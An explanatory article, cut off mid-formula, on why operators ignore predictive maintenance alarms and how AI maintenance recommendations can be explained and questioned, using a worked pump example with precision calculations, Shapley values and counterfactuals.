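# Transparency and feedback channels in AI maintenance systems

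## How an AI maintenance system reaches a recommendation and who acts on it

Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine only when measurements of its condition suggest that it will soon need attention. An AI maintenance system is software that takes in sensor data from pumps, trains, turbines or production lines, estimates whether something is going wrong, and advises operators when to inspect or repair the equipment. Here, "operator" means anyone who runs, inspects or repairs the equipment and receives the system's advice.

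The older approaches to maintenance are simpler than the predictive one. A firm can wait until a machine breaks, which requires no spending beforehand but can lead to lost production, a large repair bill and sometimes damage to neighbouring parts. Or it can replace parts at fixed intervals, based on statistics for the whole population of such machines. This prevents many breakdowns, but it discards sound parts, and parts that wear out early still fail. Calendar maintenance can also introduce faults. For *A cross-sector analysis of human and organisational factors*, Golightly, Kefalidou and Sharples (2017) interviewed 13 experts from railways, manufacturing, nuclear power and other sectors, and heard about sites where hardly anything failed because staff inspected far more than they needed to, although each inspection risked introducing a fault. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami,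 Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes the predictive approach as an attempt to establish the exact condition of each machine and step in at the right moment for that machine.

Advice from AI maintenance systems often goes unused. Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, write that earlier research repeatedly found decision-makers refusing to adopt such advice in their working procedures. A common explanation is that operators ignore systems they can neither see into nor correct. The corresponding remedies are transparency, meaning some account of why the system gave its advice, and feedback channels, which carry an operator's verdict to the people or software able to change the system. Judging this explanation and its remedies requires knowing what happens between a sensor reading and a repair, which is easiest to follow in a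 single case.

In this invented example, a plant reviews 1,000 pump-weeks (one pump for one week), and 20 of them contain a developing fault in a bearing, the part that holds the spinning shaft in place. In one pump-week, Pump 17 receives an alarm because its fault score is above the 30% threshold. The alarm comes with a recommendation to inspect the bearing within a week. Nobody at the plant yet knows whether the bearing is damaged.

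### From readings to a score

The ISO standard *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007) divides the software's work into six blocks: data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and advisory generation. The first block outputs digitised readings, each with a time reference and a quality mark such as "good", "bad" or "unknown".

A vibration sensor can take thousands of readings a second, each of which means little on its own. The second block therefore condenses them into features, which are computed quantities that describe the machine's state. A feature can be simple, such as an hourly average or the difference in pressure between a pump's inlet and outlet. It can also come from a Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a vibration signal into the frequencies it contains. For example, a ball rolling over a pit in a bearing's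 track knocks at a regular rate. This knocking can appear as a peak in the frequency spectrum even when noise hides it in the raw signal.

ISO expressly leaves out how errors carry over from one block to the next. This is a large omission because a badly calibrated sensor produces bad features, which lead to a bad score, and the operator gets an alarm that looks much like one from a worn bearing.

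The next stage is the model, where Pashami and colleagues distinguish between anomalies, faults and failures. An anomaly is any significant departure from the machine's healthy behaviour. A pump that runs warm on a hot day, for example, may be only an anomaly. A fault is a departure beyond what is acceptable for the equipment, such as a pitted bearing. A failure is a fault that has permanently disrupted the machine's function, such as a seized bearing.

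An anomaly detector learns the pump's normal behaviour, either from its own history or from a fleet of similar pumps, and scores each new stretch of data by how far it departs from that. It needs no labelled examples of faults, which is useful because faults are rare, and it can detect problems that nobody anticipated. However, it responds to anything unusual, so an unusual production run can score as high as a cracked bearing.

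A fault classifier learns from past cases that people have labelled as healthy or as a particular fault. It can point to a specific cause, such as a bearing rather than a blocked inlet. But it depends heavily on those past cases, and Pashami and colleagues point out that fault data are scarce and often come from idealised conditions. If the classifier identifies the wrong part, the crew replaces a healthy component and the failure still happens.

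A third type of model estimates remaining useful life, the time left before the machine can no longer do its job. These forecasts are hard to check because engineers have to wait for the machine to wear out, and identical machines under similar conditions can last for quite different times. It is easier to forecast only whether a part will fail within a fixed period. Pashami and colleagues cite work on the air systems of city buses that used a three-month period. To train such a model, engineers label past observations from the run-up to a failure as faulty and those from failure-free running as healthy.

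Specialists disagree about which of these methods count as predictive maintenance. *A Survey on Predictive Maintenance for Industry 4.0* (2020) reserves "predictive" for methods that narrow down when a failure will happen, which excludes condition monitoring by itself. Pashami and colleagues use the word broadly, arguing that nobody can forecast a machine's decline without first diagnosing its present state. The broad usage suits a discussion of how operators respond to advice, since they may have to act on an alarm from any of these models.

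In each case the model is a function that takes a week's features *x* and returns a score *s* = *f*(*x*). The system raises an alarm when *s* is greater than a threshold *t*, which is 0.30 for Pump 17. If the model estimates remaining useful life, the system instead raises an alarm when the estimate falls below some number of days. A score of 0.30 can safely be read as a 30% chance of a fault only if somebody has compared the model's scores with what inspectors later found.

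### From alarm to inspection

Someone also has to choose the threshold *t*. Lowering it catches more faults, and catches them earlier, but also sends people out to more machines with nothing wrong. Precision, the share of alarms that correspond to a real fault, doesn't measure how many faults the system misses.

Newer systems make the same trade-off through written instructions. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reproduces the instructions for an agent, a program built on a large language model, that reads machine data and predicts faults. The agent is told to raise an alarm as soon as possible, because early warning makes maintenance easier to schedule. It is also told that a wrong prediction from too little data wastes time and reduces the human's trust, that silence about a real fault counts as a failed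 prediction, and that even a correct message about a healthy machine is a nuisance. These instructions serve as a threshold, but they are easier to read than a number and much harder to adjust by a known amount.

An alarm shows only that a score has crossed a threshold, while a recommendation has to name an action and usually a part and a deadline. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, built an agent at IBM to produce recommendations, using data from 11 chillers (large cooling machines). An engineer or facility manager types a request that names the machine, the task and the time frame. The agent then writes and runs code that maps alerts to categories of failure, ranks them by frequency and severity, and proposes work orders. It can also suggest bundling related jobs into one visit.

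A work order turns a recommendation into an assigned job. According to Zhou and Patel, it includes a description of the problem, the equipment concerned, a priority, and the estimated and actual hours of labour. They found that staff had written the chillers' existing work orders by hand and in jargon, sometimes incompletely and without any code for the type of failure. They had to devise a scheme of 137 failure and maintenance codes before they could analyse the history. So although work orders should connect recommendations to their outcomes, they may be the least orderly part of the process.

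Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes how staff handled alarms in a German car maker's chassis division, which employed about 1,500 people and was introducing predictive maintenance. The software used rules that staff had drawn up from experience, and machine learning was a possible improvement. When a reading crossed a threshold, the alarm went to the person running that part of the plant, who had to inspect the equipment on site and decide whether the alarm mattered. People in this role often pooled their alarms and dealt with the urgent ones first. Doubtful cases could go to a meeting of specialists, who might decide, for example, to leave a suspect part in place until the weekend and keep a spare next to the machine. The account rests on company documents and four interviews, so it is good evidence of how such a workflow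 can run, but not of how often it runs that way.

### Who knows what, and who answers for the result

Automating the whole sequence is possible in principle but seldom happens in practice. Some of the people Herrmann interviewed imagined a system whose alarms were nearly always right and which would also find a repair slot, assign staff and order parts, with a person approving each stage. Pashami and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a wind turbine, where a repair depends on spare parts, transport to the site, available staff and weather fit for climbing a tower. The experts Golightly and colleagues interviewed also described planning as still mainly a human task. Those interviews are almost a decade old, but Zhou and Patel's agent also only proposes work orders, which people then act on.

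Each of these people holds information that may never have reached the model. The person who runs Pump 17 starts and stops it, prepares the production runs and does small repairs, and so may know that the pump handled an unusual product that week. A planner knows which spare parts are in the store and which shift is short of people. Technicians and design engineers can often tell whether an odd reading indicates damage or is rare but harmless. The data analyst knows which combination of readings drove the score, but may never have seen the pump. Some information is held outside the firm, such as the automotive fault codes Golightly and colleagues mention, whose meanings the manufacturers do not disclose. Much of what people know about how the sensors, data links and analysis affect one another is undocumented, and is lost when they change jobs.

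Sensor data is sometimes more informative than local knowledge. In one of Golightly and colleagues' examples, the crew knows that a train has a faulty door but not which one. The sensor data can identify the door and the type of failure, so the crew can spend the night repairing it instead of looking for it. An operator who trusted only local knowledge would lose that repair time.

Responsibility for a mistake depends on where in the process it occurred. Suppose the plant stops Pump 17 and the bearing turns out to be sound. An operator or planner decided to stop the pump, but whoever set the threshold at 30% had already determined roughly how often such stops would occur. If the bearing seizes after an operator has overridden the recommendation, that is, decided not to follow it, the record shows who made that decision. An operator who fears blame therefore has a reason to follow even a doubtful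 alarm. If the bearing seizes without any alarm, the operator had no recommendation to override, and the people who chose the sensors, trained the model and set the threshold share responsibility. At the car maker, the person who received an alarm was responsible for judging it, while an unfounded alarm or an unannounced breakdown could lead a group of specialists to reconsider the rules and thresholds. This arrangement assigns responsibility within the firm but does not settle legal liability.

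### Seeing, overruling and changing

Calls for "transparency" or "control" tend to conflate three things that a firm can give an operator separately. The first is an explanation of the recommendation, which for Pump 17 might be that a peak in the vibration spectrum pushed the score over 30%. The second is the power to overrule a single recommendation and leave the pump running until the weekend. The third is the power to change the system itself by moving the threshold, rewriting a rule or retraining the model, which changes future alarms for every pump.

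A firm can easily let operators reject a recommendation without showing them the reasons for it. Golightly and colleagues' interviewees complained of suppliers who sold "black boxes", products whose analysis was opaque to the buyer. An operator with such a product can still decline a recommendation to stop a pump, but has to decide without knowing why the system made it. In other cases, an operator can see a full account of the reasons on screen but has instructions to comply regardless.

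Herrmann's second case, the customer service team of a pump manufacturer, comes close to having all three. Its software combines fixed rules with an anomaly detector. When the detector flags an anomaly, data analysts help the service technicians understand which readings triggered the flag, and the technicians help judge whether it matters. The team then decides what to do about the customer's pump. If they confirm the finding, they add it to the software as a new rule, which the software can display the next time the rule triggers an alarm. At the car maker, by contrast, managers considered reserving lasting changes for a few "key users", partly because they feared that employees would tamper with the thresholds to save themselves work.

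A feedback channel lets an operator report a problem with the system but not change it. If an operator reports that Pump 17's bearing was sound, for example, the alarms stay as they are until someone acts on the report. By contrast, an override determines what happens to one pump on one occasion, and it may leave no record that anyone could learn from.

Van Oudenhoven and colleagues offer some support for treating these things as separate. From a literature review and interviews with six experts, they identified four factors that help people adopt predictive maintenance: trust between the decision-maker and the model or its maker, control in the decision-making process, enough mental capacity for the task, and a sensible allocation of decisions within the organisation. They list trust and control separately, though six interviews cannot show how much each factor matters. If trust and control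 are distinct, an experiment that gives operators an explanation but no new powers tests only the first kind of access, and a disappointing result would not be evidence against the other two kinds.

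## Why operators set recommendations aside

An operator who ignores an alarm is often right, because many alarms are false. Of the 1,000 pump-weeks in the invented plant, 20 contain a developing bearing fault. Suppose the model raises an alarm in 18 of those 20, and also in 5% of the 980 healthy pump-weeks, which is 49. It classifies 949 pump-weeks correctly, an accuracy of 94.9%. But only 18 of the 67 alarms concern a real fault, so the precision is 27%.

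Accuracy is a poor guide here because faults are so rare. A system that never raised an alarm would be right in 98% of pump-weeks and would be useless. Precision depends on the share of pump-weeks that contain a fault (π), the share of faults the model catches (*r*) and the share of healthy pump-weeks it wrongly flags (*a*):

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *a*(1 − π)) = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049) ≈ 0.27

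Catching the last two faults would raise precision to only 29%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to about 42%. For half the alarms to be real, the model could wrongly flag no more than 18 of the 980 healthy pump-weeks, or about 1.8%.

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

An alarm that is usually false still carries information. A pump that has triggered an alarm has a 27% chance of a developing fault, compared with 2% for a pump picked at random. An inspection is worth its cost when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of a fault, *L* is the loss that early repair avoids, and *c* is the cost of inspecting.

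Say an inspection costs €500 and catching a bearing fault early saves €10,000. The expected saving from each inspection is about €2,700, so the plant should inspect every time. Ignoring all 67 alarms would save €33,500 in inspections and cost €180,000 in failures. (This assumes that inspectors find every fault and that every fault would otherwise end in a failure.)

The answer changes when the costs are different. If a standby pump takes over whenever Pump 17 stops, a failure might cost only €1,500, and the expected saving of about €400 no longer covers the cost of the inspection. If inspecting the bearing means halting a production line at a cost of €5,000, even the chance of avoiding a €10,000 failure doesn't justify it. The plant carries out 67 inspections to find 18 faults, a precision of 27%, so the avoidable loss has to be at least 3.7 times the cost of an inspection.

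A high override rate does not by itself show that operators are irrational. It may reflect a low alarm threshold, a cheap failure or an expensive inspection. Operators are also unlikely to know the precision of the alarms and have to guess it from a handful of cases. If alarms are independent, the first five will all be false for about one operator in five.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a tendency to respond less often, or more slowly, to alarms, including real ones, after a run of false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested it in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*. They gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the percentage of alarms that were true. The others responded to nearly all the alarms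 or nearly none.

This matching is a bad strategy when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. An operator who responded to a random 27% of the plant's alarms would carry out 18 inspections and find about five faults, leaving 13 to develop. The operator should inspect after every alarm if inspections are worthwhile on average, and after none if they aren't.

False alarms can also affect what people do when the system is silent. In *On the independence of compliance and reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had students perform a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for faults in a simulated system. The aid was prone to false alarms for some students and to misses for others. The aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more. Students became less willing to act on its alarms and to rely on it when it was silent. The equivalent at a plant would be a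 technician who skips the flagged pumps and makes extra rounds of the unflagged ones.

Evidence from real work is less discouraging. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed 495 alerts of possible mid-air conflicts from five American control centres. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they neglected the true ones or reacted to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

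Controllers can quickly check an alert against the traffic on their own screens, while somebody standing next to Pump 17 can't see inside the bearing. Maintenance may therefore be closer to the laboratory setting, where people had little except the alarm's record to judge it by. This is an inference, since none of these three studies involved maintenance.

### Aversion to algorithms, and the opposite

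People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this "algorithm aversion" and tested it in five studies. In some studies, participants used application data to forecast how well business students would do, and in others they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Participants first saw a statistical model make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or on the human's, which in most of the studies meant their own.

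The model made mistakes but was more accurate than the humans. Even so, people who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen the model outperform the human, so their choice was likely to cost them money.

An operator who has checked several flagged bearings and found them sound is in a similar position to those participants, but in the experiments the model was known to be the better forecaster. Until someone shows that following the alarms at a plant gives better results than the operator's own judgment, "aversion" is a guess about why the operator overrides them.

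People do not distrust algorithms in general, either. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore report six experiments. In most of them, people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. The tasks included guessing a person's weight from a photograph and predicting how popular a song would become. Lay people moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

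The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants generally had not watched the algorithm fail, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It weakened further among national security professionals who made forecasts for a living, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. An experienced technician who has their own view of the pump and has seen the system fail meets all of these conditions. Although none of the experiments involved maintenance work, they suggest that technicians may start with plenty of goodwill toward a new system and lose it within months.

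### What people want from a prognostic system

In *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems*, Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues (2025) from TU Dortmund and other universities asked people with maintenance experience how much they value accuracy and transparency. They used the example of software that predicts how many more flights an aircraft engine can make. Participants compared criteria in pairs, marking on a scale from 1 to 9 how much more important one was than the other. A standard procedure, the analytic hierarchy process, turns such comparisons into weights that add up to one.

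Performance received a weight of 0.61, effort (the time and skill needed to set the system up) 0.21 and transparency 0.18. Nearly all of the performance weight went to predictive accuracy rather than speed. Multiplying accuracy's share by the performance weight gives accuracy about 55% of the total weight in the decision, three times as much as all forms of transparency combined.

The researchers also built three systems and tested them on simulated engine data from NASA. A neural network that predicted remaining life directly from the sensor readings had a typical error of 13.5 flights. A system that looked for past engines with a similar pattern of wear had an error of 14.2, and one that first sorted engines into states of health and then applied rules had an error of 21.2. With the participants' weights applied, the systems scored 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 respectively. The opaque neural network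 therefore scored level with, or barely above, the system that compared past engines, which was nearly as accurate and much easier to follow.

These scores were calculated, and although participants ranked the three systems' charts for clarity, they did not have to choose a system or act on its advice. They were recruited through an online platform in April 2020, and half of them finished in little more than six minutes. The paper also gives two sample sizes, 83 in the methods and 120 in the results. The weights may therefore not be reliable to the second decimal place, but the gap between accuracy and transparency is probably too wide to be explained by which participants were counted.

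Participants' experience made little difference to how much weight they gave performance, but it did affect the kind of transparency they wanted. Everyone preferred a chart of the individual prediction to an explanation of the model's overall logic, but people with moderate experience were more interested in the overall logic than novices or experts were.

Choosing a system and following its alarms are different decisions. A buyer can compare accuracy figures for two products, but an operator with an alarm on Pump 17 sees only that alarm, not the system's accuracy. The operator may want an explanation because it seems to be the only way to judge whether the alarm is a good one.

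### No visible reason, and no way to object

The experts whom Golightly and colleagues interviewed expected people who did not know where a system's data came from, or how it would be used, to distrust the system and eventually reject it. They also gave practical reasons for suspicion. Staff can't always tell whether guidance from two suppliers' opaque products is comparable, and if a supplier has brought a product over from another industry, nobody at the site knows whether its thresholds suit the new equipment. One interviewee suspected that some suppliers had something to hide, saying "it is a black box for a reason".

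Some firms wanted a black-box system because it looked simple. The interviewees also warned that a plain red, amber and green display could hide uncertainty and encourage false trust. Opacity can therefore lead people to follow bad advice as well as reject good advice. Most of the 13 interviewees had designed, supplied or deployed such systems, so they were largely describing how other people react.

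In the Smart Industry trade article *If AI isn’t the problem, what is?* (2025), Nick Haase describes a plant whose operators abandoned an expensive predictive maintenance system within weeks. A technician told him that the recommendations "felt random" and that nobody could see where they came from. At a food processing site, a supervisor said that her team used to ignore unexplained alerts about a mixer until it failed. After the site introduced a new data platform, the alerts cited similar past failures and named the repair procedure, and repair times fell by half.

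These are anecdotes, and Haase co-founded MaintainX, which sells maintenance software. At the food processing site, the data, the reasons given, and the precision of the instructions all changed together, so any of them could have shortened the repairs. Haase also watched a technician correctly ignore a critical alert that turned out to be a model error.

Another grievance is having no way to object. Suppose Pump 17 sets off an alarm whenever it handles a certain product, and the operator knows why. The operator can override the alarm each time, but if nobody records the reason, it will return with the next batch. After a while it makes sense to stop reading these alarms, and a real fault would then go unnoticed. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people used an imperfect algorithm more readily when they could adjust its forecasts slightly, which is some experimental evidence that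 having a say in the result matters.

### Control over one's work

A group at Eindhoven University of Technology has studied why the intended users of predictive maintenance accept or reject it. Its work began with *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, which lists trust and control among four factors in acceptance. The researchers started from a human-centred model of work that covers how a new technology changes people's tasks and their organisation. They derived ten propositions from the literature about how people make decisions with these systems, then checked the relevance of each in six expert interviews. The study did not observe anyone responding to an alarm, so it can't establish how many overrides result from loss of control.

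Van Oudenhoven's *Behavioral Maintenance Management* is a research plan that focuses on how much control decision-makers have and how much they want. It includes interviews at two companies about when and why people reject advice. Only planners schedule maintenance at the private company, while technicians can also do so at the public one, which allows a comparison of two ways of allocating control. The plan also includes online experiments that vary how much control people have and how the system words its advice. The researchers hope to repeat these experiments later at industrial sites. The plan gives no sample sizes or results, so it shows which explanations the researchers thought worth testing, but not whether the evidence supports them.

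Van Oudenhoven completed the doctorate in April 2025 with the thesis *Human-Centric Predictive Maintenance* (2025). A related study from the same year, *Preparing for predictive maintenance*, covers employees' views of job demands and resources before and after a firm introduces such a system. Demands are parts of a job that require effort, such as time pressure, and resources are parts that help, such as autonomy or support from colleagues. This distinction is useful for understanding loss of control, because the same system could take away a technician's discretion and also spare them a night of searching for a fault.

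PrimaVera, the Dutch research consortium behind this work, offers firms a framework for studying employees' subjective experience of maintenance decisions. The consortium warns that the framework cannot assess the quality of the technology. A technician's complaint about lost control may be justified even if every recommendation was correct, and fixing the model would not resolve it.

### Blame, workload and the separate screen

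An inspection can be right for the plant but risky for the operator who orders it. If the operator stops Pump 17 and the bearing is sound, the lost output appears in that day's figures and somebody will ask who stopped the pump. If the operator waits, nothing happens in 49 of 67 cases, and in the others the failure may come weeks later on another shift. Where managers punish a missed failure more severely than an unneeded stop, operators have an incentive to follow every alarm. This is an argument from incentives rather than a measured effect, although Golightly and colleagues' interviewees reported that operators avoided the risk of change where the existing routine was inefficient but worked.

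Workload is easier to document. At two hours per inspection, the plant's 67 alarms take up 134 hours, of which 98 are spent on sound pumps. A new system also usually adds work before it saves any. According to Golightly and colleagues, staff had to learn the new technology, interpret unfamiliar data by hand and continue the old maintenance routine until the new system had proved itself, which could take several years. Many organisations nevertheless treated installation as the end of the project and withdrew the resources. Budgets made this worse, since a firm may fund maintenance for 12 months at a time when a system needs five years to show its value.

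Some systems fall out of use because staff rarely need them. Staff who consult a system only once a week have to remind themselves how it works each time. Where equipment wears slowly, as in power generation, long periods pass with nothing to report, and Golightly and colleagues' interviewees said that people could end up ignoring the system altogether.

Having a separate screen adds to the problem. If the alarm appears in one program and the work orders are in another, somebody has to notice the alarm, open the second program and type in the job. Researchers at NIST, the American standards institute, argue that common maintenance software keeps human and digital knowledge apart, so decision-makers turn to one or the other case by case. They add that analytical tools go underused when it is unclear which problem in the organisation they are meant to solve. Golightly and colleagues' interviewees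 drew a similar conclusion from experience, saying that a project should begin with a decision somebody has to make and then look for the data to support it.

### Which causes the two remedies could remove

An explanation most directly addresses the lack of a visible reason. It could also make a low-precision system more useful without changing the model. Suppose that the explanation for 31 of the plant's 67 alarms is a pressure reading that an unusual product is known to disturb, and that only one of those 31 alarms concerns a real fault. An operator who knows which product was in the pump can skip those alarms, saving €15,500 in inspections at the cost of one €10,000 failure. Of the remaining 36 alarms, 17 (47%) are real. The benefit depends on the explanation being accurate and on the operator having information that the model lacks, because the explanation alone doesn't show which alarms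 are real.

A feedback channel could do more to reduce the false alarms themselves. If reports about the unusual product led an engineer to correct the model and remove the 30 false alarms in that group, precision would rise from 27% to 49% for all operators, including those who had never heard of the product. A channel also addresses the complaint that nobody listens. But it doesn't help with the alarm currently on the screen, and it works only if somebody acts on the reports.

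Neither transparency nor a feedback channel addresses loss of control well. A technician who can see the reasons for a recommendation and file a complaint may still have instructions to comply, and only a manager can change those instructions. The effect of explanations on algorithm aversion is less clear, because they might make a mistake look understandable or draw attention to mistakes operators would otherwise miss.

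Explanations and feedback channels cannot address blame, short budgets, a missing link to the work-order system, or inspections that cost more than the failures they prevent. They could make some of these problems worse, because reading explanations and writing reports takes time, which an overloaded crew has little of. Even with excellent explanations and an excellent feedback channel, operators at a plant with these problems could ignore alarms as often as before.

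## How a recommendation can be explained and questioned

An operator who gets an alarm on Pump 17 may want to know why it occurred, what would have cleared it, or how often such alarms are correct. These questions need different kinds of explanation. Pashami and colleagues write that neither researchers nor practitioners have agreed on which kinds maintenance needs. In their view, a system's effectiveness depends much more on how operators respond to its alarms than on how accurate the alarms are. An explanation should therefore help someone locate the fault, judge how serious it is, or choose a repair.

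Much of the research explains only why an alarm occurred. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance: A Survey of Current Methods, Challenges and Opportunities* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) narrowed 6,932 articles to 102 that explained a model's output on a maintenance problem or used a model that people can read directly. Of these, 18 used Shapley values and 12 used LIME, two methods that divide a score among the inputs. Only one used counterfactuals. The survey also excluded 34 articles that mentioned an explanation method but showed no explanation.

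### Why did this alarm occur?

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the score. The usual method needs the model, Pump 17's features and a set of typical readings for comparison. It computes Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the score is the winnings. The share of feature *i* is:

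φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all *n* features, and S is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have Pump 17's values and the software fills in the others from typical readings. The last bracket is the change in output when feature *i* is added to S. The features can be added one at a time in *n*! different orders, and the fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. The Shapley value is the average change that *i* makes over all the orders (24 for four features).

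The shares always add up to the gap between the starting point and the final score. They are easiest to add in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a fault. A 2% chance is −3.89 in log-odds, the 30% alarm threshold is −0.85, and a 50% chance is 0. For Pump 17, the calculation goes as follows:

| Feature | Share | Running total | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
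| Starting point | | −3.89 | 2% |
| Vibration at the bearing's defect frequency | +2.6 | −1.29 | 22% |
| Temperature | +1.1 | −0.19 | 45% |
| Motor current | +0.4 | 0.21 | 55% |
| Recent overhaul | −0.2 | 0.01 | 50% |

The number of percentage points each row adds depends on the order of the rows, although its share does not. Vibration adds 20 points when it comes first and 43 points (from 7% to 50%) when it comes last, so the figure on a screen that displays "vibration: +20 points" depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

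LIME produces a similar list in another way. It makes many copies of the pump's readings with small random changes, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results, using the formula's weights as the explanation. Because the changes are random, the weights can vary from run to run. Cummins and colleagues describe a test on hard drives in which LIME gave different explanations for identical cases. They also describe two teams that compared LIME with SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, on simulated aircraft engines. One team got similar but not identical explanations, and the other got explanations that differed across the neural networks it tried.

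Shapley values become ambiguous when sensor readings rise and fall together. Suppose Pump 17's temperature and motor current both follow the pump's load so closely that each predicts the other. The table lists a share of 1.1 for temperature and 0.4 for current. But a model that used only temperature, with a share of 1.5, would have given every pump in the plant's records the same score as the original model did, and so would a model that used only current. The data therefore determine the total of 1.5 but not how to divide it between the two sensors.

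How the software fills in missing readings also affects the split. In the model that uses only temperature, if the software fills in an unknown temperature with values from random other pumps, temperature gets the full 1.5 and current gets nothing. If it estimates the temperature from the current, either reading alone is enough to raise the score by 1.5, so the formula gives each of them 0.75. Neither calculation is a mistake, but an operator who sees 0.75 next to "motor current" may well call an electrician, even though the model never uses current.

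An attribution also isn't evidence of a physical cause. Temperature's share of 1.1 reflects a pattern in the training data, where warm pumps had bearing faults more often. A worn bearing may have heated Pump 17, or the product inside it may have been hot. Cummins and colleagues describe how researchers used a causal inference algorithm to check whether a neural network had learned causes and effects from railway data. The researchers concluded that the network had learned correlations at best, and mainly blamed the limited amount of data.

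### Why this fault and not another?

A technician who knows why the score is high may still not know which part to open. A contrastive explanation subtracts the model's score for one candidate fault from its score for another and shows how much each feature contributes to the difference. If a classifier also scores Pump 17 for misalignment of the pump and motor shafts, temperature might add 1.1 to the bearing score and 1.0 to the misalignment score, so it helps explain the alarm but does little to distinguish the two faults. Vibration at the defect frequency might add 2.6 to the bearing score and only 0.1 to the misalignment score. The output is then a short statement that the vibration pattern favours a bearing fault over misalignment.

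Bearings suit this kind of explanation because damage in different places produces different frequencies. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) gives an example from a public collection of recordings of deliberately damaged bearings. The shaft turned 1,796 times a minute, or about 30 times a second. At that speed, the balls should pass a pit in the outer ring 107.3 times a second and a pit in the inner ring 162.1 times a second. The recording had a peak at 108.4 cycles a second, more than 23 times as strong as the background, and another strong peak at about twice the outer-ring frequency. The damage is therefore probably in the outer ring, and a technician who knows the bearing's dimensions can check the arithmetic.

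This method compares only the faults on the model's list. Pump 17's actual fault could be cavitation, in which vapour bubbles collapse inside the pump and damage it. If the classifier was not trained on cavitation, its comparison of "bearing rather than misalignment" may be sound even though both diagnoses are wrong.

### What should the operator check?

Many attribution methods come from image recognition, where highlighting part of a photograph is often enough to explain a result. Highlighted sensor readings are much harder to interpret. A vibration sensor that takes 10,000 readings a second produces about six billion in a week, too many for anyone to use a separate share for each. Even a window of 30 flights and 14 engine sensors has 420 cells, and an exact Shapley calculation would have to cover 2⁴²⁰ groups of cells. Developers therefore combine readings into features, estimate the Shapley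 values from a sample of groups, or use methods that need less computation.

Occlusion is the simplest of these. The software replaces a few neighbouring readings with a neutral value and records how much the prediction changes. Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks, which Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, express with a formula equivalent to this one:

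Iₜ = (xₜ − x̄ₜ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xₜ dα

Here *x* is the set of actual readings and *x̄* is a baseline, usually zero or the average reading. The calculation moves from the baseline to the actual readings in small steps and adds up how sensitive the model is to reading *t* at each step. A poorly chosen baseline distorts the result. For example, if the average comes from winter data, every pump will look warm in July.

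Developers also have to choose whether an explanation highlights moments in a recording or frequencies in its spectrum. A bearing defect makes a regular knock throughout the recording, so highlighting the important moments may mark nearly all of it, whereas highlighting the spectrum can single out one frequency. Somebody then has to work out which part that frequency corresponds to, using the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions.

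Many plants already have a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part can fail and the signs of each failure. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) describes how an assistant can use such knowledge to link an abnormal reading to likely faults and maintenance actions. For Pump 17, the system could turn "vibration at the defect frequency, +2.6" into "possible outer-ring damage; measure the bearing housing with a handheld vibration meter and check the grease for metal particles". An operator can do both without dismantling the pump. But the translation can introduce new mistakes. If the plant has since fitted a bearing with different dimensions, the system will look for the wrong frequency and may recommend the wrong check.

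### What would have cleared the alarm?

A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have led to a different output. Pump 17 would not have triggered an alarm if its log-odds had been below −0.85 instead of 0.01. If the model simply adds up its inputs, a normal temperature would have prevented the alarm, because removing temperature's contribution of 1.1 lowers the chance of a fault to 25%. A normal motor current would have lowered the chance only to 40%, which is still high enough for an alarm. Temperature can therefore determine whether an alarm occurs even though vibration contributes more than twice as much, so a badly placed temperature sensor could change the result.

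For a more complicated model, software has to search for a suitable change. Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026), in *SurvCF(t)*, built such a search for models that estimate remaining useful life. The program receives the last 20 sets of readings, a list of the features it may alter and a target, such as a predicted life 20% longer. It then looks for the change η that makes this sum as small as possible:

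λ₁[R* − R(x + η)]₊ + λ₂‖η‖ + λ₃‖Dη‖ + λ₄[d(x + η) − d(x)]₊

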